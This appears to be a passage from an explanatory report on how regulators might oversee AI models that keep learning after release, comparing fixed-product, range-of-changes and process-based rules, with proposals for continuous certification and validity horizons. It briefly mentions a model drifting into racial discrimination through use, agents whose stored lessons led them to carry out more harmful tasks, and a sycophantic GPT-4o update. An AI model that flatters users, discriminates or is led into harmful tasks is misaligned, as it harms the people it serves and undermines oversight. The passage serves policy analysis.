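Suppose a developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and had no means to detect it. The developer has the expertise but did not make the change. The software company knows the insurance business and its laws, and is perhaps best placed to limit what its product may learn.

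Assigning responsibility is easier when one company does all the training. Cursor's developers control the rewards, the tests and the release of every version, so a regulator could still hold the company responsible even though the training data came from users. Assigning responsibility becomes much harder if people run and train their own copies on their own computers. Wilf-Townsend expects regulators to consider monitoring individual copies or restricting how developers allow models to change. Monitoring copies could mean watching what people do with their assistants, which would threaten their privacy.

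Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that continual learning may prove harmless or be little more than better memory. But better memory can also cause harm. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, stored lessons made agents carry out more harmful tasks.

### The case for each kind of rule

The table groups the rules by what they cover.

| What the rule covers | Examples | What happens when the product changes |
|---|---|---|
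| A fixed product | Aircraft software; medical devices without a plan | The manufacturer seeks approval again if the change is significant |
| A range of changes | FDA change plans; Article 43(4) | The manufacturer shows that the change is within the range |
| A process of change | The EU Code of Practice; SB 53 | The developer follows its stated procedure and reports the result |

The boundaries are not exact. An FDA plan specifies a process as well as a range, and developers covered by the rules in the last row must assess or disclose risks but do not receive a regulator's approval.

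A fixed product is the easiest to certify because the version tested is the version in use. If something goes wrong, investigators know which version to examine. The disadvantage is that approval takes time. The FDA took 130 days to clear Fibresolve's plan, and a developer making one update every five hours would have produced 624 new versions in that time.

Delaying an update can also harm people, because a fixed model's accuracy can decline as patients, medical practice and equipment change. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to keep their models static anyway. The harm from an outdated model is harder to see than the harm from a bad update. *AEGIS* explains that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event, so it does not appear in the FDA's database of adverse events. A regulator that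 counted only reported failures would underestimate the harm of leaving an old model in use.

Approving a range of changes reduces the delay while keeping an outside review of the limits. This works best for products like Fibresolve, whose manufacturer can state the purpose in a sentence and measure success against known diagnoses. A regulator could approve a range for CodeBot's network access or memory size, but less easily for its honesty, which has no agreed measure.

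Rules about process can cover changes that nobody predicted, so a developer can respond to a new kind of attack within hours instead of waiting for a regulator. But the protection depends on the quality of the developer's tests and its willingness to act on the results. OpenAI, for example, reviewed the sycophantic GPT-4o update under its existing process and approved it for release.

Barez, writing for Oxford AIGI, suggests *continuous certification*, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need ongoing access to the model's current weights, its training data and the way it updates. They would also need to test saved copies of the model, so that the one in use did not learn from the tests.

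Barez proposes that evaluation reports state a *validity horizon*, the period for which their results should hold, which would be simpler to introduce. For CodeBot, a report based on simulated histories of one year could support a horizon of at most a year, and the report would expire sooner if the developer changed the update rule.
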